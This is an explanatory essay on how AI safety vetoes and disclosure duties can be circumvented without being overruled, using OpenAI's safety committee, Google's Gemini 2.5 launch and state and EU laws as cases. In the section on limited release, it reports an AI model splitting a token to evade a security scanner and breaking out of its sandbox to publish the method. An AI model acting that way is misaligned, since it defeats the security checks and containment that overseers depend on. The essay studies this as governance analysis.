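# How AI safety vetoes can be circumvented without being formally overridden

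## What a safety veto is and how it can fail without being overruled

A safety veto is the power of a body other than a company's management to block or delay a step in the development or release of an AI system on safety grounds. OpenAI has given this power to a committee of directors. The rationale is that managers face pressure from investors, customers and rivals to release products, and a body that isn't responsible for revenue may judge the same risk differently. Banks and drug makers have worked under similar arrangements for decades.

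A committee uses its veto when it refuses to let a model advance and the model stays at its current stage. An override is a formal decision by a higher authority to go ahead despite the veto. For example, a board of directors might hear the committee's refusal and vote five to two to launch anyway, with minutes that record the decision and who made it. Circumvention is less visible, and means reaching the result that the veto was meant to control without anyone using or overriding the veto, whether or not anyone intended it.

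The definition leaves out intent because intent doesn't change the outcome. A manager who calls a launch a "preview" to avoid the committee and one who sincerely considers it a test both release an unreviewed model to the public. But the definition does depend on what the veto was meant to control, which can be hard to establish. If the drafters exempted small tests because they thought them harmless, a company that runs one is using the exemption as intended. If they never considered tests, people will disagree in good faith about whether a test circumvented the veto. Circumvention also includes plain breaches, where the rule clearly covered the launch and the company did not ask for approval.

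### The five parts of a veto clause

A hypothetical safety veto might read, "The Company shall not release a frontier model until the Safety Committee has approved the release on the basis of the test results that management submits. If the Committee does not answer within five working days, its silence counts as approval."

This rule has a trigger, the event that obliges the company to go to the committee (a "release"). It also sets who is bound ("the Company"), who decides, what information is provided and how much time is allowed. A gap in any of these can let a model out without anyone being overruled.

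Suppose the company opens its new model to two million users in May as a preview and calls only the finished version, due in October, a "release". The company interprets the rule as requiring committee review only before a release, so it submits nothing in May. By the time the committee is asked to approve the release in October, the public has already had the model for five months.

"The Company" in a veto's wording refers to one legal entity. If the company gives the model to a joint venture in which it holds 60 per cent, and the joint venture puts the model into its own app, the company itself has not released it. A careful drafter would add "controlled affiliates", meaning legal entities that the company controls, usually through ownership or voting rights. This would cover the joint venture but not an independent partner with a licence, a problem that arose in practice when Microsoft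 tested OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India in 2022.

A veto can also fail because the people who hold it change. Three of the committee's five members tell the chief executive in March that they will refuse approval. Two of those three reach the end of their terms in April, and the board appoints successors who disagree with them. In May the committee approves by a genuine vote of four to one.

Management can also get around a veto by controlling what the safety committee reads. Suppose a company's testers find that its model gives usable help with a dangerous pathogen in one attempt out of forty. Management submits only a table of average scores, which doesn't show that result. The committee then approves a model that looks safer in the table than it is.

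A safety veto can fail when the committee has too little time to review the model. For example, management might announce a launch, then send the committee 600 pages about it on the Friday before a public holiday. If two members are travelling and nobody answers, the launch goes ahead by default. If the committee does answer, it will have read perhaps a tenth of the file and must either approve the model or cancel the launch on a suspicion.

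If a launch doesn't meet the veto's trigger or comes from an entity the veto doesn't cover, the committee never hears of it, but an outsider can notice that no approval exists. Gaps in the committee's membership, information or time are harder to spot because the company can produce a genuine signed approval.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) initially had no veto. When the board formed it on 28 May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy experts.

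That September, OpenAI gave the SSC a veto. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it made the SSC an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, reported that Altman was no longer a member. The SSC was to oversee launches "along with the full board", so it is unclear whether the committee alone could have stopped a launch that the other directors wanted. Company leadership was to brief it on safety evaluations for "major" releases, so someone had to decide which releases were major.

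A year later, OpenAI's change of legal form made the committee's place in the company a matter for state officials. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, but its business had since moved into a for-profit company under the nonprofit. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is like an ordinary for-profit company in most respects, but its charter also commits it to a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, its directors normally balance the shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

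OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company's public benefit corporation (PBC) through a special class of shares. These shares give the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the for-profit business, but changed course after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware also obtained a commitment that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would remain a committee of the nonprofit's board and would not move to the PBC.

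The committee is part of one legal entity but must judge launches by a business in another. Much of what California negotiated is meant to overcome this separation.

### Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the California memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025) records the promises the state relied on when it decided not to object to the restructuring. Four of its paragraphs concern the SSC.

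Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's board to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when it decides safety and security issues. The board may not weigh shareholders' financial interests against the mission, as it usually would. The same restriction applies to SSC members' decisions in that role. The rule is strong for the people it names, but it does not name the company's officers, and it applies only once somebody has classified a question as one of safety or security. A director who considers a launch date a commercial matter can still take revenue into account.

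Paragraph 9 contains the veto itself. The PBC is a separate company with its own board, so a committee of the nonprofit has a say over its actions only if a contract between the two entities grants one. That paragraph provides for a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over what the PBC does on safety and security, in line with how the company worked before the restructuring. An approval right is stronger than a right to object because the PBC cannot act on these matters until the SSC approves. Outsiders cannot tell how much the word "effective" or the reference to earlier practice weakens this right.

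Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the contract's wording and the September 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority. It also points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". The California Attorney General does receive the contract and any material amendments, so at least one outside party can check the wording.

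The memorandum quotes a little of that resolution, under which the SSC oversees safety practices at "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates", in model development as well as deployment. This is broad on two of the five parts, since it covers more than the moment of release and more than one company. It still does not cover an independent licensee. The PBC is presumably a controlled affiliate only while the nonprofit controls it, so the SSC's reach depends in part on the nonprofit keeping its special shares, which its board is free to give up.

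The SSC's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the PBC's, but paragraph 10 gives the chair the right to attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. The chair also receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on the safety and security of AI. (The other SSC members at the time were directors of both entities, so they already saw the papers.) These rights cover only what reaches the PBC's board, so if management never tells that board about a failed test, paragraph 10 does not entitle the chair to hear about it.

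Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's own policy sets capability thresholds above which a model needs extra safeguards, so a company could argue that a model below every threshold should be released. The committee can reject that argument and halt the release even if it accepts the test results.

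The four paragraphs set no minimum review period and do not specify when the PBC must bring a model to the committee. If such terms exist, they are in the unpublished contract. The notice period for changing the veto itself is also unspecified. The nonprofit must give the California Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's control or mission, but for a material change to the SSC's authority the memorandum requires only "advance notice".

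Kolter told the Associated Press in an interview that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays" until the company meets certain conditions (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). "Request" is weaker than the "require" of paragraph 11, but one word in an interview is weak evidence, and he has since testified in court to two formal delays. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of the company, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, but could also turn out to be just words on paper.

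### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the division of labour for an ordinary launch and the safeguards that different model capabilities require. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches a "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

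The trigger covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards work does not address. This includes deployments that are not releases, such as significant agents that only OpenAI staff use.

Once a model is in scope, it goes through automated tests, and the results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or different launch conditions, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The SSC has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports and information. The board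 may reverse a decision or impose a different course.

The SAG holds no veto by the definition above. Leadership appoints its members and chair, the members serve one-year terms, and leadership can decide without it. The framework explicitly states that the SAG cannot "filibuster". But the SAG, made up of leadership's appointees, makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case.

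The memorandum and the framework differ more seriously over the SSC. The memorandum gives the committee a right of approval, so a launch cannot go ahead until the committee agrees. Under the framework, leadership decides, the SSC may review the decision, and the board may reverse it. Reversal works only if someone raises the matter in time, and a model is difficult to recall once it is public. The two documents are compatible if leadership waits for the committee in practice. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony in which Kolter mentions requests for more data "prior to final review", which suggests that leadership does wait at least some of the time, although the framework does not require it to.

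No later version has resolved this. The current Preparedness Framework, Version 2 of 15 April 2025, predates the PBC. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. But OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the older document for details of who decides on deployment.

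In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also found that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under the existing framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said at the end of September that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, in-house use and release in turn.

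OpenAI appears to have published no replacement for Version 2 by early December 2026. Version 2 is therefore still the public account of who decides, and it includes neither the SSC's approval right nor its power to halt a model that has passed every threshold.

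## Three views of the problem

People disagree about how much the gaps in these arrangements matter. OpenAI and Google defend limited releases as a way to find dangers that laboratory tests miss, so they would call much of the supposed circumvention good practice. The coalition Not For Private Gain sees faults in wording and implementation that OpenAI can fix. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until the crisis of November 2023, think no wording will remain effective inside a company that depends on shipping products, and want governments to do the checking.

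### Limited release as a way of learning

OpenAI's case depends on how it expects AI to advance. *How we think about safety and alignment*, its post from early 2025, says the company now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at all mental work, to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, each system is practice for the next. Users find ways to abuse it that no tester thought of, the company fixes what it can, and society has time to adjust. If that is right, OpenAI argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The post contrasts this with the possibility that AGI arrives in one sudden jump. Earlier systems would then teach little about it, and developers should treat each one with more caution than its power seems to warrant. OpenAI says it took this approach when it at first withheld GPT-2.

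The post doesn't discuss vetoes, but it implies that if a company learns about a model's dangers by letting a few people use it, a committee that must approve every such trial delays the evidence it needs to make its decision. Part-time directors also couldn't study a file for every trial, so they would either approve most trials without reading the files or keep safety researchers waiting.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from its staff's use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behaviour that its existing evaluations had not caught. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran, so that the scanner never detected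 the whole token.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

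This is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss, but weaker evidence against a veto. The pause worked because few people had access and OpenAI was watching them, and a committee could have approved a trial on those terms. Small trials can also have effects outside the company. During one internal evaluation, the same model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted its results to a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but outsiders had already seen it and reused the method. A day after the post appeared, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

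Google gives more modest reasons for early launches. It has told developers that it releases experimental models to gather feedback, deliver updates quickly and "highlight the pace of innovation" at the company. It warned them not to use these models in finished products, and said that what it learns from them informs wider releases. Only the feedback has much to do with safety, and the other two reasons would apply to any product launch.

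Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson said that the company had completed its internal safety evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). That August, after British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust, it told Fortune (2025) that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had also checked the model. By Google's account, it published the report late but did not skip the testing.

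Both companies concede a good deal. Google accepted that it should test before even an experimental launch and publish something afterwards. OpenAI calls pre-deployment evaluations "essential" and expects that some future models may carry risks that outweigh their benefits. It might restrict such a model to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, presents iterative deployment and the SSC's power to delay a release as parts of one system.

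Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objects to the burden of proof in the company's argument. Fortune (2025) reported that he thinks the 2025 post favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A committee held to that standard could hardly ever refuse a release, because OpenAI itself argues that much of the evidence appears only after people start using the model.

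### Gaps that OpenAI could repair

The Not For Private Gain coalition opposed OpenAI's restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the nonprofit's approval right, which gives it a veto, as the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan. The statement also warns that the way OpenAI carries out the agreements may matter more than their text. The coalition's September 2026 report examines how OpenAI has carried them out.

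The SSC's members are all part-time board members. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people for grant-making and general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. A committee without staff depends on management to tell it which test results matter, and has nobody to check what management says.

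The coalition also worries about directors with conflicting loyalties. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The agreements with the attorneys general require a second such director within a year of the restructuring, which closed on 28 October 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

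OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out no safeguards for a model at the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to write them before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before they were written. The coalition judges that OpenAI then improvised measures such as isolated test environments and tighter network access, when it should have been able to take them from an existing standard.

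None of these repairs requires a new kind of institution. OpenAI can hire staff, appoint a director and finish a document, and the agreements already require part of this by obliging the PBC to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. The coalition also wants OpenAI to disclose more about how the committee works. If the company delays, the attorneys general can enforce the agreements. They could also intervene if the SSC failed, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release.

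Some evidence suggests that the veto already works. Kolter testified that, besides the two formal delays, the committee's requests for information had held up a model "many other times", and that nobody had pushed back. The coalition finds this encouraging, but OpenAI has not published when the delays happened or why. A week's delay to a minor model would be much weaker evidence than a month's delay to a flagship.

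The coalition objects to the Hugging Face tests because OpenAI continued them after warning signs and did not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It does not object to limited testing in itself. It also accepts much of Toner and McCauley's argument about incentives. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep their duties to two boards separate. The nonprofit also holds a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition fears that this could bias the SSC towards speed, a risk that a better definition of "release" would not address.

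### A check outside the company

Toner and McCauley (2024) published *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* in The Economist six months after they left the board. They argue that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI with its nonprofit board, and "it didn't work". They conclude that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments must start building regulation now.

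For a safety veto, this argument concerns who controls the details. The people who want a launch also help define what counts as one, prepare the committee's papers and set the date. If a drafter closes one gap in the rules, those people still have the same reasons to find another. They may do so honestly, because people under pressure to ship tend to see the convenient reading of a rule as the natural one.

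Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, disputed this account. They replied that an external review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the old board did not dismiss Sam Altman over concerns about product safety or security. Even if Toner and McCauley are right, the episode is imperfect evidence about vetoes, because removing a chief executive threatens investors and staff far more than delaying one model does. A board that fails to remove a chief executive might still manage to delay a model. A better test would be whether the SSC has ever refused a launch that mattered greatly to OpenAI's revenue, but nobody outside the company knows.

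Others have since extended the argument. A commentary in Fortune (2026) described the board crisis as a contest between charter and capital in which "the capital won". An article in Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional law, argued that safeguards cannot depend on the goodwill of the people they bind. It added that product rules like the EU's AI Act are not enough either, because they cannot govern choices made inside a company.

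Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, blames competition. His example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense while rivals pressed ahead. Competition is a harder problem for internal vetoes than greed, because it affects even a company whose managers want the veto to work. Thomas proposes that the industry write binding rules under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

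The companies have moved some way towards this. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published a framework for federal oversight, and Google's borrowed the FINRA structure (Thomas, 2026). In the autumn, the White House and leading developers made a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

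Supporters of outside regulation admit that it has problems. The Fortune commentary concedes that regulators are years behind and that companies are drafting the real rules in the meantime. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that much of the technical expertise is inside the laboratories and should inform government standards, but it doesn't want developers alone to set them.

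Moving the check outside the company also achieves little if the company still chooses the wording of the rules. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, can penalise OpenAI for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI wrote that document. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the newer document largely leaves out models that only staff use.

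### Where they part

The disagreement comes down to five points:

- What counts as a release. OpenAI promised a system card for deep research, its tool for long research tasks, before it expanded access. Nolan and Kahn treated the card as late because it came weeks after the first launch. The British lawmakers, in a letter that PauseAI (2025) published, told Google that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not remove its safety obligations.

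- Whose acts count, including those of partners, affiliates and the developer's own staff. OpenAI presents limited in-house use as part of how it tests a model. Not For Private Gain wants to know whether the SSC had any say in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face breach.

- Whether a lack of time or information can empty a veto. Toner testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Kolter's testimony suggests that the present committee can hold up a model until it gets the data it wants.

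- Whether a company can change the committee until it agrees. Not For Private Gain hopes that more directors with a single loyalty would make the SSC harder to capture. If Toner and McCauley are right, investors and managers will eventually get a board they can live with.

- Whether anti-avoidance and disclosure rules work. An anti-avoidance rule extends a restriction to arrangements made to escape it, and judges them by substance and not by form. A broad one might also catch the honest trials that OpenAI defends. Not For Private Gain puts much of its hope in published reports, whereas Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants the law to require companies to report incidents.

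## Whether a preview, a limited test or a regional rollout counts as a release

If a rule forbids a company to "release a frontier model" without approval, the company can dispute two of the terms. It can say that it hasn't released the model, because the launch is only a preview, a test or a trial in one country. It can also say that the model isn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The company's own staff usually decide such questions before the safety committee knows they have come up.

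A committee that refuses a model before launch delays the product, but refusing it after a five-month public preview takes a working product away from customers. Management can also argue that the preview has caused no disaster, although five months without one is poor evidence about rare and severe harms. The committee may never review the model at all, because nothing obliges a company to end a preview.

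A company can honestly use the label "preview" to warn customers that prices, usage limits and the model's behaviour may change, and that they shouldn't build a business on it yet. But these warnings are about reliability. A preview and a finished product can run on the same model, and if that model can help someone make a pathogen, it can do so in either product.

### ChatGPT as a research preview

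OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a "research preview", free to use, and said it wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Five days later, Altman announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users. OpenAI began selling a subscription in February 2023 and never relaunched ChatGPT as a finished product.

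Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT launched, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024). She called it one example of how Altman had kept information from the board for years, misrepresented events and sometimes lied. In her May 2026 testimony, which came from a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she added that she was used to the board not being informed about things, according to Daily Journal.

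OpenAI responded to the podcast through its chair, Bret Taylor, who said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" and cited the WilmerHale review. Entrepreneur India's *We Learnt About ChatGPT Launch on X* quotes him as saying that the review had ruled out safety, the pace of development, the company's finances and its statements to investors as reasons for Altman's dismissal. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* objected that Taylor had not addressed Toner's specific claims. The objection is right about ChatGPT, because the board's reasons for dismissing Altman in 2023 have no bearing on what it knew about the launch in 2022.

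The trial didn't settle what the directors knew about ChatGPT. Musk's lawyer told Altman that Toner and three other witnesses had testified that he lied to them or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly denied that the directors heard of ChatGPT only after its release.

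Staff may innocently have seen ChatGPT as a new interface to familiar technology, hardly worth a board paper. Developers had been able to use models from the same family for months through OpenAI's programming interface, and the launch post described ChatGPT as a "sibling" of an earlier model, InstructGPT. If staff did see it that way, they misjudged which change mattered. The model was only a little different, but it was now available to far more people and to a much wider range of them. A trigger that applies only to new models would miss that change.

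Nobody circumvented a formal veto in this case. OpenAI's safety committee did not yet exist in 2022, and no public rule appears to have required the board to approve a launch. The directors controlled the company and could have asked questions or demanded a delay if they had known about the launch.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment

The disputes of 2025 were about promises to publish safety information, which are weaker than a committee's veto. But they also depended on what counts as releasing or deploying a model, because that was when the companies had promised to publish the information.

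Google had made several such promises. Nolan and Kahn recount that at the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the state of the art at the time. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, it signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in the assessment.

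Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to the public on 25 March 2025. Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it "our most advanced model for complex tasks" in the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, and said it led common benchmarks by meaningful margins. People could use it in Google AI Studio, a website for developers, or through a paid Gemini subscription. By the end of March, Google had extended it to all users of the Gemini app, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March*. Google had not yet published a model card, the report in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests.

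Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the technology site TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had not yet published the card because the release was "experimental". She said Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes the card at the production launch. She added that Google had already run its safety tests. The policy is coherent, because a card written in March might have described a version that Google was about to change.

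TIME reported Doshi's explanation alongside a message that Google had posted on X a few days earlier, when it gave the model to its hundreds of millions of free users. "We want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap," Google wrote. That is a legitimate commercial motive, but it is hard to reconcile with describing the release as "limited".

Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview" at the same time. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, describes the two versions as essentially the same model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) deferred the detailed technical report to a third stage, after the 2.5 series became "generally available". On 28 April, Google added results from specific evaluations to the card.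 According to TIME, these showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The detailed report followed in June. The public had access to the model throughout, but how much Google disclosed about it depended on its label.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said Google might not have finished its safety tests before the launch, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports both explanations, along with Google's reply that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". In *Gemini 2.5*, which announced an enhanced reasoning mode for the same model called Deep Think, Google said it was taking extra time for more safety evaluations and further advice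 from safety experts because it was "defining the frontier" with this system. Google would have had little reason to do this if it wanted to skip its tests, so the announcement counts somewhat against Bankston's first explanation.

In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google on 29 August of a breach of trust. The signatories, who now number 63, proposed a definition of deployment: "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed". They also asked for a timetable for future safety reports, the names of the outside testers and the dates of their tests.

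Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and stood by its testing and reporting. It said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after 25 March, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to launch. Google may still have technically kept its promise, because companies agreed in Seoul to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

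The parliamentarians' definition would have settled the Gemini case. It might not cover a launch in which a company invites two million people from a waiting list, because a service closed to everyone else is arguably not "publicly accessible".

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, it declined to publish a system card, its name for a model card, on the ground that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". It did not dispute that the launch was a release. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

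OpenAI had some support in the text of its promises for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the current state of the art. OpenAI also published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini when it released them two days later. One could argue that if a company's strongest models have passed their tests, a weaker one needs no report of its own.

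That argument works only if the weaker model is weaker in every respect that matters for safety and has safeguards at least as good. Scoring lower on "many benchmarks" doesn't establish either point. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model. GPT-4o's evaluation had found certain risks below the level at which OpenAI would have held it back. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

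A company that defines "frontier" by comparison with its own best model can exempt every other model it sells. The exempt models also get stronger every year, so this year's second-best may outperform last year's best. This gap may matter more for a safety veto than the preview label, because a preview tends to lead to a launch that everyone calls a release, while a model that is exempt at launch may never come before the committee.

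OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly avoids the problem, because its trigger depends on what a model might be able to do, whatever the company calls the model or its launch. But that trigger sends the model only to the internal Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have to bring a preview, or another model like GPT-4.1, to the Safety and Security Committee.

### How three laws define the moment

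Legislators have had to define the same moment in order to decide when a developer owes the public a report. California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its trigger is the verb "deploy", which covers letting anyone outside the company use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access that a developer gives outsiders "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". (The wording here follows AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text.)

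The exclusion is sensible because without it, a developer would have to publish a report on a model's dangers before letting outside experts look for them. Many developers would then give fewer experts access. But the text doesn't specify whose purpose counts, or how many people can evaluate a model before the evaluation becomes a launch.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Google would have had to publish this report by 25 March 2025 if SB 53 had applied then and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been large enough to fall under it. It would have been exempt only if it could show that it had opened the model mainly for development or evaluation,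 and its message about getting the model into people's hands would not have supported that claim.

SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A model therefore still counts as frontier if its developer releases a better one two days later. The definition could miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update it.

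The company still decides when a modified model is different enough to need a new report. SB 53 requires one for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and each large developer's framework must describe how the developer decides when a modification is substantial. A company whose test counts few changes as substantial could present what is practically a new model as an update, but it would have to publish that test in advance and follow it.

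New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Its text repeats California's definition of "deploy" and its exclusion word for word (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the two states require identical transparency reports. Unlike California's law, New York's covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation, such as a missing report, and up to $3 million for each later one.

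The European Union's AI Act uses "placing on the market", an older concept from product law. A developer places a general-purpose model on the market when it first supplies the model in the Union for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions, which for AI systems means testing outside a laboratory or simulation. The Act has no general exception for previews, though it has a separate procedure for real-world tests of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, with an approved plan and a time limit.

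The EU Act also sets a deadline that doesn't depend on a launch, so calling the launch a preview does not affect it. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

### A free preview for two million people

Suppose a large Californian company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It offers the model free to two million people in one country and calls this a preview. Users can rate the answers, and the company studies the ratings. It publishes no safety report, because it plans to publish one at the paid worldwide launch in six months.

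Under California's definition, the users are third parties and the company has made the model available to them for use, even though they pay nothing. The company's only defence is that its primary purpose was evaluation, and it can cite the ratings as evidence. But the users came to get their own work done, and no plausible evaluation needs two million people. A court would probably call this a deployment, though the company could dispute the wording. It would have a much better case if it had recruited 5,000 people and given them tasks to try.

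SB 53's definition doesn't mention any country. California's courts generally presume that state laws don't govern conduct outside the state, but a company based there would struggle to rely on that presumption, because SB 53 requires it to publish a report on its own website. In New York, the company can make the same argument about purpose and can also argue that the act doesn't apply because of where the preview runs. If the preview runs in Brazil, the act applies only if some of the model's development, deployment or operation happens in New York, though one team of engineers in Manhattan might be enough.

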